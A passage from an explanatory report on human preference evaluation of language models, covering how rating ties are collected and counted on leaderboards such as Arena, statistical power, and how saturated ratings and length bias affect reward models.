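Teams can also collect both kinds of judgement from the same reading. Wang and colleagues had annotators score two answers before choosing between them, and the preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. Some of that agreement may come from annotators who wanted their choice to match the scores they had just given. Asking for the preference first would avoid this, although the scores might then follow the preference. A quicker option is to ask after each comparison whether the preferred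 answer is good enough to use. Like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, this question could still reveal a large decline.

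## Should raters be allowed to call a tie?

When two answers are almost equally good, a rater may have only a faint preference, or none. TTS Arena, a public site for comparing computer-generated voices, makes listeners choose anyway, under the rule "One choice, no skips" (*Voting*). The instructions in *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, let annotators call a tie but told them to do so "sparingly, only if you really can't decide".

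### The case for forcing a choice

Wang and colleagues banned ties in HelpSteer2-Preference because a tie lets annotators avoid a difficult comparison. They had no comparison group that could call ties, so their data can't show whether the ban made annotators look harder at small differences. A team could test this by giving a random half of its raters a tie option, including some pairs where the better answer is already known, and checking which half picks that answer more often.

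Banning ties also captures preferences that a rater might consider too slight to report. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) suggests that such preferences can be accurate, at least when the judge is a language model. The judge had given the same score to both answers in 3,662 pairs where one answer was better by the reference standard. When it compared the answers directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. This test left out pairs that were equal by the reference standard, where any choice would have been a guess. The judge was also allowed to call a tie and rarely did, so the result supports direct comparison more than it supports banning ties.

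Banning ties didn't get rid of undecided pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues dropped the 22% of pairs whose votes averaged out to zero before training their reward models. They also dropped pairs whose three most similar votes were more than two points apart. No annotator could vote zero, so among pairs within that two-point limit, an average of zero can only come from annotators who split between "slightly better" for one answer and "slightly better" for the other.

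A split like this might mean that the annotators saw no difference and guessed, or that they had opposite tastes. With a tie option, annotators who saw no difference would mostly have called a tie, while those with opposite tastes would still have split. Guesses can also pass the filter when all three annotators happen to pick the same answer.

Dropping the split pairs loses a little information. If each annotator independently picks the better answer with probability p, the majority in a two-to-one split is also right with probability p, so the split is as informative as a single vote.

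### What a tie option costs and saves

The two models from the earlier example can show when a tie option helps. The perceived difference between their answers again has a mean of 0.5 in the better model's favour and a standard deviation of 1.41. If the better model wins a share p of the decisive votes, the number of decisive votes needed for 80% power with a 5% two-sided test is approximately:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

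Dividing n by the share of votes that are decisive gives the number of comparisons. In this table, the analyst sets ties aside:

| What raters do | Ties | Decisive votes won by the better model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every preference, however faint | 0% | 63.8% | 100 |
| Guess when the difference is under 0.7 | 0% | 62.3% | 127 |
| Call a tie when the difference is under 0.7 | 36% | 69.1% | 80 |
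| Call a tie when the difference is under 2.0 | 82% | 78.9% | 114 |

In the third row, the better model's answer looks better by more than 0.7 in 44.4% of comparisons and worse by more than 0.7 in 19.8%. The better model therefore wins 69.1% of decisive votes (44.4/64.2). The study needs 51 decisive votes, which takes about 80 comparisons (51/0.642). The fourth row relies on only 21 decisive votes. The formula is rough for so few, and an exact test would need somewhat more.

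Eighty comparisons with ties allowed are as informative as 100 in which raters must report every preference, because a preference fainter than 0.7 favours the better model only 54% of the time and a simple count gives it the same weight as a clear one. A graded preference can avoid this problem without a tie option. If a difference under 0.7 counts as one point and a larger one as two, the study needs about 82 comparisons. This works only if raters report their faint preferences honestly. If they guess, the tie option is clearly better.

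Raters can call ties fairly often. The number of comparisons needed stays at about 80 until roughly half of votes are ties, and passes 100 only when about three-quarters are. Beyond that point, the team loses too many useful preferences.

Raters also need to agree on how small a difference counts as a tie. Suppose half of them call a tie when they see a difference under 0.7, and the other half when they see one under 2.0. The study then needs about 99 comparisons, which loses nearly all the benefit of allowing ties. The more decisive half also casts 78% of the decisive votes, so if the two halves like different things, its preferences will dominate the result. Win rates from the two groups aren't comparable either, because the better of the same two models wins 69% of decisive votes in one group and 79% in the other. A team that reports a win rate that excludes ties should therefore also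 report the share of ties.

Ignoring ties can make a study seem to need fewer comparisons than it does. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, discards ties and estimates that 90% power requires 2.63/d² decisive votes, where d is the margin over 50%. A model that wins 56% of decisive votes would need 2.63/0.06², or about 731. If 36% of votes were ties, collecting that many decisive votes would take about 1,140 comparisons.

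A tie option also makes careless raters less harmful. If a tenth of votes are careless and the rest are honest forced choices, the study needs about 124 comparisons when the careless raters pick an answer at random, but about 111 when they click "tie". Raters who call nearly everything a tie are also easier to catch than raters who pick at random.

### Guesses and the order of the answers

Raters who have to guess may not guess at random. Suppose that raters who see a difference of less than 0.7 always choose the answer shown second. If the better model's answer always comes first, it wins only the 44.4% of comparisons in which it looks clearly better, and the worse model appears to win. Showing each model first half the time corrects the direction of the result, but the guesses still add noise, and the study needs about 127 comparisons, as in the second row of the table.

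HelpSteer2-Preference has a lean of this kind, though its cause is uncertain. The overall preference favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. Most of the gap, 3.7 points, comes from slight preferences, where a small pull towards the second position would matter most. But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The helpfulness scores lean the same way, with the second response ahead in 39.3% of pairs and behind in 33.9%, but they don't settle the question because annotators scored the responses in the same task in which they compared them. Showing the same pairs to new annotators with the order of the responses reversed would settle it.

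### How a tie button can restore the ceiling

The example assumes that raters call a tie when two answers look close in quality. Some may instead call a tie whenever both answers are good enough. The two habits affect results for strong models very differently.

Suppose raters compare the strong models, with average qualities of 2.5 and 3.0, and call a tie whenever both answers are above 1.5, the level at which they would give five stars. Otherwise they pick the better answer. Both answers are above 1.5 in 79% of comparisons, so only 21% of votes are decisive, and in nearly all of those exactly one answer is below 1.5. The study now needs about 184 comparisons, the same as the number of star ratings each model needed. Each comparison involves reading two answers, so the total amount of reading is also the same.

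If raters call a tie whenever both answers are good enough, the tie button groups those answers together just as the top star rating does, and comparing them has no advantage over rating them separately. The instructions should therefore say that a tie means the answers are equally good, and that a rater who prefers one of two excellent answers should choose it. A team can check for this habit by including test pairs in which both answers are excellent but one is better. If raters call those pairs ties but can pick the better answer when the tie button is removed, they are using it to mean "good enough".

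### What ties mean on a public site

Visitors to Arena get no training in when to call a tie. Tang and colleagues studied three sets of votes from the site, covering text conversations, web search and questions about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were ties.

Rating systems for games treat a draw as a sign that two players are evenly matched, so they move the players' ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues tested whether this makes sense for language models. They went through the votes in order, predicted each result from the ratings so far, and then updated the ratings, either after every vote or only after wins and losses. Skipping the updates after draws improved the predictions by an average of 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on which of four rating systems they used, even though the systems still had to predict draws.

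These gains are relative and small. With Bradley-Terry ratings on the web search votes, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. But leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using fewer votes. The usual way of treating draws apparently lowers accuracy slightly, though a different treatment might still get useful information from them.

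Tang and colleagues then looked at which prompts led to draws. They sampled 3,000 text battles and had the language model GPT-4.1 rate each prompt's difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for prompts rated 0 for difficulty as for other prompts, and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of other prompts ended in a draw, about 48% of the easiest ones would. The earlier question about the capital of Australia is both very easy and objective.

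The ratios apply only to the lowest label on each scale. Prompts with a difficulty of 1 to 5 showed no significant difference, so draws did not steadily become rarer as prompts got harder. The labels also came from a single model, and voters may not have found the same prompts easy.

The gap between two models' ratings barely predicted whether a battle between them ended in a draw. Even among the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely. Tang and colleagues take this as further support for the view that draws are weak evidence that models are equally capable.

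That is right about models, but it doesn't follow that the answers differed in quality. In the invented example, raters call a tie only when two answers look close, yet the gap between the models still has a small effect:

| Gap in average quality | Forced choices won by the better model | Ties when the difference is under 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 36% |
| 1 | 76% | 30% |

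Each model's answers vary so much from prompt to prompt that a strong model and a somewhat weaker one often produce answers of similar quality. A tie can therefore be a sound judgement of two answers but weak evidence about the models that wrote them.

This may also explain an apparent conflict with Lee, who found that ties on Arena are concentrated among pairs of models with small preference margins. If ties become gradually more common as the margin shrinks, the pattern can be clear in an average of hundreds of votes per pair but too weak to help much in predicting a single vote.

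### "Both good" and "both bad"

A single tie button also records two equally good answers the same way as two equally bad ones. If most ties are between good answers, the prompts are too easy to separate the models and the team needs harder ones, but if most are between bad answers, both models need work.

Arena has offered a "both are bad" button, separate from "tie", since April 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million votes that visitors cast between then and August 2024. Voters chose "both are bad" 17.0% of the time and "tie" 18.7%. The total, 35.7%, is within the range that Tang and colleagues give for draws. Tang and colleagues use only one value for a draw, so their draws probably include both kinds of vote. If easy prompts lead to ties between good answers and hard prompts lead to ties between bad ones, combining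 the two kinds of tie could hide part of the effect of difficulty.

Chen and colleagues tracked votes from month to month on pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions that a company promises not to update. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties hardly moved. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

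The order of the models was more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, so voters had apparently become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. Individual visitors became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher in their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers had been. On the freelancing site, by contrast, standards fell and ratings inflated.

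Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, topic and difficulty, but their data did not include the prompts themselves, so unmeasured changes in what people asked could explain some of the rise. They also can't tell whether voters raised their standards or noticed more faults by reading more carefully.

More voters were rejecting both answers. With a single tie button, an analyst would have seen only that the share of undecided votes was rising by about 1.6 points a month, and might have concluded that the models were becoming harder to tell apart.

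A "both bad" button also has a drawback: a voter who clicks it can't say which answer is less bad. On Arena, the extra rejections replaced decisive votes, so the leaderboard probably lost a preference with each one. A "both good" button has the same drawback at the top of the scale. "Equally good" would be a safer label, because "both good" encourages raters to click it whenever both answers are good, the habit that restored the ceiling in the invented example.

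Several projects let raters call a tie either "both good" or "both bad". Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard whose users choose between "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" and "both bad", although the ranking treats the last two identically. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of synthetic speech in Indian languages, used the same four options. Its raters first gave an overall preference, which they could not change later, and then judged the same pair on six specific qualities. These further judgments can reveal differences between two recordings that a rater has called equally good.

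Others think extra buttons make the choice less clear. In *Add "both bad" option*, ChuckMcSneed asked for that button on Judge Arena, a site where people compare language models that act as judges. Another user agreed, complaining that voters had no way to object when both judges gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to something that deserved a 2. A representative of Atla, the company behind the site, replied that "A", "B" and "tie" already cover every outcome without overlapping, and that adding "both bad" would lead to "both good", "both mediocre" and so on.

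Atla's reply is correct if the question is only which answer is better, but the users wanted a way to say whether either answer is any good. A single row of buttons can't record both judgments without losing information, so Chen and colleagues suggest asking raters separately which answer is better, with no tie option, and whether the answers are acceptable. The team would then have a preference from every comparison and could still count the pairs in which both answers are good or both are bad.

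Raters may still guess under this design. To reduce guessing, a team could let raters who barely see a difference choose "slightly better", or keep a tie option for answers that seem equally good. In *Command A* (2025), which describes a language model for businesses, annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, could label common faults, and then chose between "much better", "slightly better" and a tie. Using the strength of the preferences did not change how the models ranked, but the extra options helped annotators feel confident in their votes.

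### What Arena offers now

Arena appears to have kept its four options. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, released data on votes cast between April and July 2025, with each result recorded as a win for one model, a win for the other, a tie or "both bad". Arena's *Product Changelog* for May to October 2026 lists no change to the voting buttons. In its current instructions, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (updated in November 2026), Arena asks visitors to vote for the response they prefer but doesn't name the buttons.

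None of these options means "both good". A tie on Arena can therefore mean that both answers were excellent or both were passable, so the share of ties can't show how often the site's prompts are too easy for the models.

The same four options can also produce different shares of ties. *RSI Arena* (2026) used them in a four-day event held online and at a conference on language models, and counted votes only from people who had had time to read both answers. Of 1,291 votes, 12% were ties and 10% were "both bad", compared with about 19% and 17% in the data that Chen and colleagues studied. The models, prompts and voters also differed, so it is unclear whether the vote check explains the lower shares.

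A tie on Arena can also affect the next vote. When a visitor continues the conversation after voting, two new models take over. If one answer won, both models receive it as part of the conversation. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each model receives a different one of the two earlier answers, so the next comparison depends partly on which answer each model received.

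## How should ties be counted when models are ranked?

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so whoever runs a leaderboard has to decide how to count them. On Arena, about a third of the votes are ties.

### Four treatments of the same hundred votes

Suppose model A beats model B in 40 votes, loses 20 and ties 40. Leaderboards usually report strengths on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

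gap = 400 × log₁₀(odds)

The simplest treatment is to drop the ties. A then has 40 wins to 20, or odds of 2 to 1, and leads by 120 points.

Another option is to count each tie as half a win for each model. A then has 40 + 20 = 60 wins and B has 20 + 20 = 40, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 and A leads by 70 rating points. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022) also lists a cruder rule that counts each tie as a whole win for each model. Under that rule, A has 80 wins to B's 60 and leads by 50 rating points. The rule also turns 100 votes into 140 results, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

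The other two treatments change the model instead of the data. Let a and b be the strengths of A and B, as before. In the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, a model wins only if its answer looks better by more than some margin:

P(A wins) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + κ exp(b))

P(B wins) = exp(b) / (exp(b) + κ exp(a))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The margin is the natural logarithm of the parameter κ (unrelated to Cohen's kappa). If κ is 1, the margin is zero, ties never happen, and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry. We can fit the example using r = exp(a − b), the ratio of the two strengths after exponentiation. A won 40% of votes, so its odds are 0.4/0.6, which the first formula sets equal to r/κ. B won 20%, so its odds are 0.2/0.8, which the second formula sets equal to 1/(κr). Multiplying the two equations gives κ² = 6, so κ is 2.45. Dividing the first by the second gives r² = 2.67, so r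 is 1.63 and A leads by 85 points.

The Davidson model, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, write it like this, apart from the letters for the strengths:

P(A wins) = exp(a) / D

P(B wins) = exp(b) / D

P(tie) = ν √(exp(a) exp(b)) / D

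D = exp(a) + exp(b) + ν √(exp(a) exp(b))

D makes the three chances add up to 1, and ν (nu) controls how common ties are. Dividing the first formula by the second gives exp(a − b), which must equal 40/20, so the lead is 120 points, the same as with the ties dropped. ν is 0.4/√(0.4 × 0.2), or 1.41.

### Why the same votes give different gaps

Each of these leads answers a different question about A and B. The intervals below are approximate 95% confidence intervals that treat the votes as independent:

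| Treatment | A's lead | 95% interval | What the lead means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 120 | 27 to 214 | A wins 67% of decisive votes |
| Half wins | 70 | 17 to 124 | A earns 60% of the points |
| Rao-Kupper | 85 | 20 to 150 | A would win 62% of votes if raters reported every preference, however faint |
| Davidson | 120 | 27 to 214 | A wins twice as often as B |

All four treatments indicate that A is probably better, with about the same confidence, because the smaller leads have narrower intervals. They differ only in the size of the lead. The same votes can produce a lead of 70 on one leaderboard and 120 on another. A reader who converts these leads into win rates with the usual Elo formula gets 60% and 67%, although A won 40% of all votes outright.

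Software can also make the half-win interval too wide. If it treats the result as 60 wins in 100 ordinary votes, the interval runs from 1 to 140, because the calculation leaves out the fact that 40 of the votes were ties, each counted as exactly half a point. The error grows with the share of ties. Resampling the original votes, ties included, avoids it.

The choice matters most when ties become common for reasons that have nothing to do with the gap between the models. Suppose A always wins two decisive votes for each one it loses, but the site's visitors ask easier questions, so more votes end in ties:

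| Share of ties | Drop ties, or Davidson | Rao-Kupper | Half wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 40% | 120 | 85 | 70 |
| 80% | 120 | 67 | 23 |

When ties count as half wins, A's lead over B shrinks from 120 points to 23, even though A still wins the same share of the comparisons in which raters have a preference. Scale compression therefore also occurs in leaderboards built from comparisons. Half-win counting has the same effect when raters use the tie button to mean "good enough".

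Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose. The 23 might suit someone choosing a model for easy questions, since the choice usually won't matter. But it would mislead someone asking which model is more capable, particularly as Tang and colleagues found that draws on Arena depend more on the prompt than on the gap between the models.

In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) rounded the outputs of nine programs that detect toxic comments to "toxic" or "not toxic", then compared the programs in pairs, counting ties as half wins. Two programs tied whenever they gave the same verdict, which happened in 88% of comparisons. The best program was right 89.5% of the time and the worst 75.4%, so the worst made more than twice as many mistakes. These accuracy figures are rough because the "right" answers were the majority verdict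 of the programs themselves. The paper's published Bradley-Terry strengths put the two programs only about 55 Elo points apart. The comparisons preserved the order of the programs much better than the spacing, and the order's correlation with accuracy was 0.93.

### When the treatment changes the order

When only two models are compared, these four treatments of ties all rank them the same way, because the model that wins more votes is always ahead. With three or more models, the ranking can depend on the treatment. Suppose models X and Y have each faced a reference model, R, in the same large number of votes. X beats R in 30% of its votes, loses in 10% and ties in 60%. Y beats R in 60%, loses in 25% and ties in 15%.

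| Treatment | X's lead over R | Y's lead over R |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 191 | 152 |
| Half wins | 70 | 127 |
| Rao-Kupper, one margin for all pairs | 74 | 179 |
| Davidson, one tie parameter for all pairs | 118 | 214 |

If ties are dropped, X ranks first, because it wins three decisive votes for each one it loses, while Y wins 2.4. Y ranks first under the other treatments, including Davidson's model, which gave the same result as dropping ties in the example with A and B.

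This happens because the Davidson formula for the probability of all the votes counts each model's points as its wins plus half its ties. The best-fitting strengths are those that make each model's expected points equal its actual points. So if all the models have met the same opponents equally often, Davidson ranks them in the same order as half-win counting, and only the spacing differs. With two models, the tie parameter can adjust to fit the one pair, so ties don't affect the gap. But with X, Y and R, one parameter has to cover both pairs, and X's many ties pull its estimated strength towards R's.

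The right order depends on why X ties so often. If its answers are close to R's in quality, the ties are evidence that X isn't far ahead, and dropping them discards that evidence. If X received more easy prompts than Y, the ties result from the prompts. The vote counts don't show which explanation is right, but a team that has kept the prompts can compare X and Y on prompts of similar difficulty.

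### Letting each pair have its own margin

A single margin fits these votes badly. The Rao-Kupper model in the table predicts ties in 40% of X's votes and 34% of Y's, but the actual shares are 60% and 15%. If each pair has its own margin, the model matches both shares exactly, and X's lead becomes 117 points and Y's 131. Y is still ahead, but by 13 points instead of 105.

Separate margins are easy with two pairs. A leaderboard with 150 models has 11,175 pairs, many of which have met rarely or never. A factored tie model for chatbot rankings deals with this by building all the margins from a few numbers per model:

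H = GΦᵀ + ΦGᵀ

H is a table containing the margin for every pair. G contains the numbers to be estimated, k for each model, and Φ is a fixed table with k orthogonal columns (ᵀ swaps rows and columns). In the simplest version, k is 1 and Φ is a column of equal values, so the margin for models i and j is gᵢ + gⱼ, up to a constant. Each model then has its own tendency to tie, and only 150 numbers have to be estimated instead of 11,175. A larger k allows for finer patterns, such as two models that tie unusually often with each other but not with other models.

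Extra parameters nearly always improve a statistical model's fit to the votes the analyst already has, so a fairer test is whether they help it predict new votes. Even then, most of the gain may be in predicting how often a pair will tie rather than which model wins.

The same flexibility would not help the Davidson model. If every pair had its own ν, ties would no longer affect the strengths. The result would be identical to dropping the ties, which would put X back in first place.

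### Do the tie models fit better?

Huang and colleagues consider it more natural to use a model that includes ties than to split each one in half. Wainer tested this and found the opposite. He compared up to 16 standard machine-learning algorithms on as many as 132 datasets, rather than chatbots judged by human votes. The more accurate algorithm on a dataset won, but the two tied if the difference was small relative to how much accuracy varied between parts of the dataset. He then tested the Davidson model, which includes ties, against three simple rules: drop ties, split them, or give both sides a win.

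A good model's 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the observed counts. On the full data, the simple rules' intervals contained 85% to 95% of them, and the Davidson model's contained 38%. Davidson also scored 4,730 on a standard measure of predictive fit, where lower is better, compared with 760 to 824 for the simple rules. Wainer calls this unexpected, since Davidson was designed for ties and the rules are improvised.

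The result may be weak evidence about the Davidson model. The simple rules convert or delete ties before fitting, so they have only wins to predict, while Davidson has to predict both wins and ties. Fit scores for different data aren't comparable. The published formula also looks wrong. It is labelled as the chance of winning when there is no tie, but its denominator includes ties, so for two equal algorithms it can give one in three when the correct answer is one in two. If the program used the formula as labelled, it would have predicted too few wins, which could account for much of the poor fit, but the mistake may be only in the label.

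Alternatively, one tie parameter may have been too few. Some of the algorithms were closely related, such as two versions of gradient boosting, and related algorithms tend to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Language models from the same company may behave similarly, which would favour the factored model over the plain Davidson model.

Huang and colleagues raise a separate concern, that ties can be inconsistent with other verdicts. For example, A may tie with B and B with C, yet A beats C. They consider both this pattern and cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, to be sources of instability in a leaderboard. To reduce them, they have a language model judge each pair on several rewordings of a prompt, then discard the versions that produce too many of these inconsistencies.

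This makes sense for cycles, but even a perfectly consistent judge can produce the pattern with two ties if it calls small differences ties. If the three answers have qualities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and the judge calls a tie when the difference is under 0.7, A and B tie, B and C tie, and A beats C. Discarding prompts with this pattern may remove those on which the models were close, and so make the models look further apart than they are. Their design also compares every pair of models on every prompt, so the Davidson model and half-win counting produce the same order whichever prompts the filter keeps.

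The number of results per model often matters more than the ranking method. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 ranking methods, including tie models and voting rules, on 20 language models. Each model attempted 30 problems from each of four mathematics competitions, with 80 attempts per problem. Two models tied when both were right or both were wrong. With all 80 attempts, the methods' rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with a ranking by plain accuracy, so about 6 of the 190 pairs of models were in the opposite order. Depending on the competition, 19 to 34 methods reproduced the accuracy ranking exactly. With one attempt per problem, even the best method had a correlation of only 0.78 to 0.86, or roughly 13 to 21 pairs in the wrong order.

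This is reassuring for a benchmark on which every model answers every question, but less so for a public site. There, models face different mixes of opponents and prompts, and handling ties differently can change the ranking.

### What happens as models converge

When the leading models become more alike, the better one wins fewer of the decisive votes, and fewer votes are decisive. This table uses the same power and test as before, with invented shares of ties:

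| Decisive votes won by the better model | Ties | Lead with ties dropped | Lead with half wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 70 | 45 | 300 |
| 55% | 50% | 35 | 17 | 1,560 |
| 52% | 60% | 14 | 6 | 12,200 |

The last row needs 41 times as many comparisons as the first. The smaller margin multiplies the requirement by 25, and the extra ties multiply it by another 1.6. Counting ties as half wins doesn't lower these numbers, because it shrinks the lead and the noise together.

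Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that Bradley-Terry rankings need many more comparisons when ties are frequent. If 88% of comparisons are ties, a team would need about eight times as many comparisons to collect the same number of decisive results as it would without ties. They also compared models on rewritten film reviews and similar texts, using an automatic measure of overlap with a reference, and replaced a growing share of the results with ties. The ranking's correlation with the one based on average scores still stayed strong, at 0.8, until half of all results were ties.

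That 0.8 is less reassuring than it sounds. The simulation involved five models, and on Spearman's measure, which the study uses elsewhere, a ranking of five models scores 0.8 when two pairs of neighbours have swapped places. The simulation also assigned ties at random across all results. Real ties may be more common between closely matched models, as Lee found on Arena, and would then remove the votes needed to separate neighbours.

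Levtsov and Ustalov also ranked three imaginary models that all answered at random. Each had an accuracy of 50%, as expected, but the pairwise method still favoured one of them, so a ranking can put one model first even when the models are equally good.

For this reason, a rank needs an interval just as a score does. Suppose four models have scores of 1500, 1495, 1492 and 1488, each with an interval of 8 points either way. All four intervals overlap, so each model could be anywhere from first to fourth, and a few hundred new votes might reorder them. About seven times as many votes would narrow the intervals to 3 points either way. The top model could then be first or second, the next from first to third, the next from second to fourth, and the last third or fourth.

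Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cautious test that can miss a real difference. If the scores are independent and each has an interval of 8 points either way, the interval for their difference is 11.3 points either way. The models at 1500 and 1488 differ by 12 points, which is more than 11.3, so there is reasonable evidence that the first is better even though their intervals overlap. A direct estimate of the difference is a better check when choosing between two particular models.

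### Public leaderboards in 2026

Arena now gives every model a unique raw rank and a rank spread, which is the best and worst positions the model could hold given all the confidence intervals. In the example above, all four models would have a spread of 1 to 4 but raw ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so anyone who quoted only the raw ranks would report a winner that the data can't support.

A tie in the rank spread is different from a tied vote. Two models can share a spread because too few people have compared them, even if none of their votes were ties. Models that tie in most of their votes can still have clearly separate ranks if there are many votes and one model wins nearly all the votes that aren't ties.

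Huang and colleagues cite the 2024 paper on Arena as an example of counting a tie as half a win for each model. The formula Arena has published for an extended version of its scores allows only a win for one model or the other, so ties must first be dropped, split or recoded. Readers can check the current practice because, under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of the votes, and the site logs changes to its method. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes that code, which runs all the site's leaderboards and includes a reweighting step for models with fewer battles. When some models have fewer battles than others, different treatments of ties can produce different orders.

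The Elo-like scale can also mislead readers. Arena says that multiplying the fitted strengths by 400 and adding 1000 is purely cosmetic, which is true as long as the reader knows which logarithm the strengths use. Odds of 2 to 1 are 120 points on the chess scale, which uses base 10, but would be 277 points if the strengths were natural logarithms multiplied by 400.

TTS Arena has no tied votes to count because it makes listeners choose. According to TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the site fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and ranks voices by the lower end of the confidence interval. A voice rated 1500 ± 20 therefore ranks below one rated 1490 ± 5, since 1480 is less than 1485. Hariri and colleagues suggest lower bounds as one option for near ties. Ranking by the lower bound keeps a new voice from taking first place on a few lucky votes, but if two voices are equally good, the one with more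 votes will usually rank higher.

A team that publishes its own ranking can avoid most of this confusion by reporting wins, losses and ties for each pair alongside the scores. Readers can then count ties in whichever way suits their question. If dropping the ties and splitting them give different orders, as they did for X and Y, the team should look at the prompts that produced ties before it names a winner.

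## What happens when a model is trained on saturated ratings?

If ratings hit a ceiling, a team may be unable to tell which of two models is better. If the team also trains its next model on those ratings, that model gets little extra reward for writing excellent answers instead of good ones.

### What a reward model learns from fives

A regression reward model learns to predict ratings by minimizing the squared error:

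loss = (r − s)²

Here s is the rating and r is the model's prediction. Two five-star ratings are identical targets, but the model can still learn that one kind of answer is better if raters give it five stars more often. In the five-star example, suppose all the variation in perceived quality comes from raters who disagree about the same answer. With unlimited data, the reward model's predictions would match the average ratings worked out earlier: 4.82 and 4.93 stars for answers of quality 2.5 and 3.0, and 3.00 and 3.48 stars for answers of quality 0 and 0.5. The same half-point improvement in quality therefore adds less than a quarter as much reward near the top of the scale.

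The size of the gap matters because developers usually reward a language model for high-scoring answers but penalize it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give the standard solution to this trade-off:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

A smaller β lets the model move further. If β is 0.2, the gap between 3.00 and 3.48 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by 11, while the gap between 4.82 and 4.93 multiplies them by only 1.7. Developers could lower β to strengthen the effect, but that would also amplify every mistake in the reward model's scores.

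Some developers convert ratings into pairs, with the higher-rated answer as the winner, so equal ratings produce no pair. If one rater scores an answer from each strong model, the two ratings are equal 79% of the time, compared with 26% for the middling models. In 99% of the strong pairs that remain, one answer got five stars and the other got fewer. A reward model trained on these pairs therefore learns mostly what makes a rater take off a star, and very little about what makes an answer excellent.

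Wang and colleagues tried this conversion in early experiments for HelpSteer2-Preference and found the results "comparatively lackluster", though they give no figures. They suspect that annotators who rate answers individually aren't thinking about how the answers compare.

### When length decides

Once quality no longer affects the reward, anything else that does can decide which answer wins. Suppose a reward model caps quality at 5 and has a slight bias towards long answers:

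reward = min(quality, 5) + 0.001 × words

A weak model writes four answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Later, a stronger model writes four answers of the same lengths, each two points better:

| Answer | Words | Weak model: quality | Weak model: reward | Strong model: quality | Strong model: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 3.0 | 3.40 | 5.0 | 5.40 |
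| 2 | 300 | 3.5 | 3.80 | 5.5 | 5.30 |
| 3 | 250 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 200 | 4.0 | 4.20 | 6.0 | 5.20 |

The developer keeps the weak model's best answer (answer 3) but the strong model's worst (answer 1). All four of the strong model's answers have reached the cap, so their rewards differ only because of their lengths. The length bias was there from the start, but it was too small to matter while the answers still differed on the capped scale.

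The loss is clearer when the developer chooses from more answers. Suppose the developer draws 16 answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to length. The reward stops rising with quality at the last cut point, 1.5, and the length bonus affects the choice only among answers that have reached this cap. Without the cap, the chosen answer would on average be 1.77 points better than the model's typical answer. With the cap, the gain is still 1.69 for a middling model with an average quality of 0, but only 0.29 for a strong model with an average of 2.5. The strong model's gain comes from rejecting the few answers below the cap.

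A reward model trained on real ratings would probably flatten out gradually instead of stopping at a fixed cap, but the same length bias would still matter more near the top of the scale. If each extra word adds 0.001 stars, it takes 477 extra words to raise the score as much as half a standard deviation of quality does in the middle of the five-star scale, but only 110 near the top.

Answers sometimes get longer in training. When Wang and colleagues trained a language model with their best reward model, its average answer on one test grew from about 1,730 to 2,200 characters. They argue that the extra text was meaningful, because the model's score on another test, which corrects for length, rose from 38.1 to 57.6. GPT-4-Turbo judged both tests, and they acknowledge that it may not be able to assess the strongest models properly. The growth in length is consistent with a length bias, but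 it doesn't show that a ceiling caused it.

### Ratings and preferences compared

HelpSteer2-Preference has both ratings and preferences for the same answers, so Wang and colleagues could train reward models on each type of data and compare them fairly. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The researchers tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better answer higher, and its overall score is its average accuracy over four categories.

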